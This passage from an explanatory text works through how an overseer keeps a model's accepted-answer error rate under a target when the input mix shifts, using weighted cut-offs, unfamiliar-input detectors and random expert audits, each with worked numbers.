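which is how much more common that kind of question is now. The overseer then chooses the most permissive cut-off for which

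$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,L_i + w_{\text{next}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{next}}} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i$ is 1 for an accepted wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the marked set has 800 short questions and 200 long ones, and a cut-off lets through 10 wrong answers to short questions and 12 to long ones. Without weights the bound is 23/1,001, or 2.3%, which meets a 3% target. If half of all questions are now long, short ones get a weight of 0.625 and long ones 2.5. For a long question the bound becomes 38.75/1,002.5, or 3.9%, and the overseer needs a stricter cut-off.

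The 1,000 marked cases are now only about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones, because the long questions carry so much of the total weight. If a kind of question never appeared in the marked set, its weight is infinite and there are no marked cases to apply it to. The weights are also hard to estimate when the change is in subject or wording, which are harder to measure than length. Reweighting assumes that the model errs as often as before on any given question, so it can't correct for a new model.

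A separate detector can look for unfamiliar inputs and send them to an expert, whatever the spread is. This would help with the Indian photographs if the detector picked up the difference in cameras. Ovadia and colleagues note that some detectors need examples of unfamiliar inputs in advance or a "none of the above" class in training, so they may miss kinds of change that the developer didn't foresee. Detectors also test whether an input is unfamiliar, while the overseer needs to know whether the model's reasoning about it is unreliable. A detector trained on mild and moderate eye disease might refer every severe case, including the many that the classifier gets right, and one trained on algebra could miss a very hard algebra problem because the subject is familiar.

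Random audits don't depend on the score. An expert checks a random sample of the accepted answers, which also exposes errors that every noisy pass repeats. In the example, the overseer might audit 100 accepted answers from each batch and investigate if 8 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is still 3%, this raises a false alarm in about 1% of batches. If the rate jumps to 13.2%, the audit detects the increase 96% of the time.

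Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 3% to 5%, the same audit detects the rise in only 13% of batches. Detecting it 95% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, takes about 1,400 audited answers per batch. The experts were already reviewing 1,182 flagged answers, so the audit would more than double their work.
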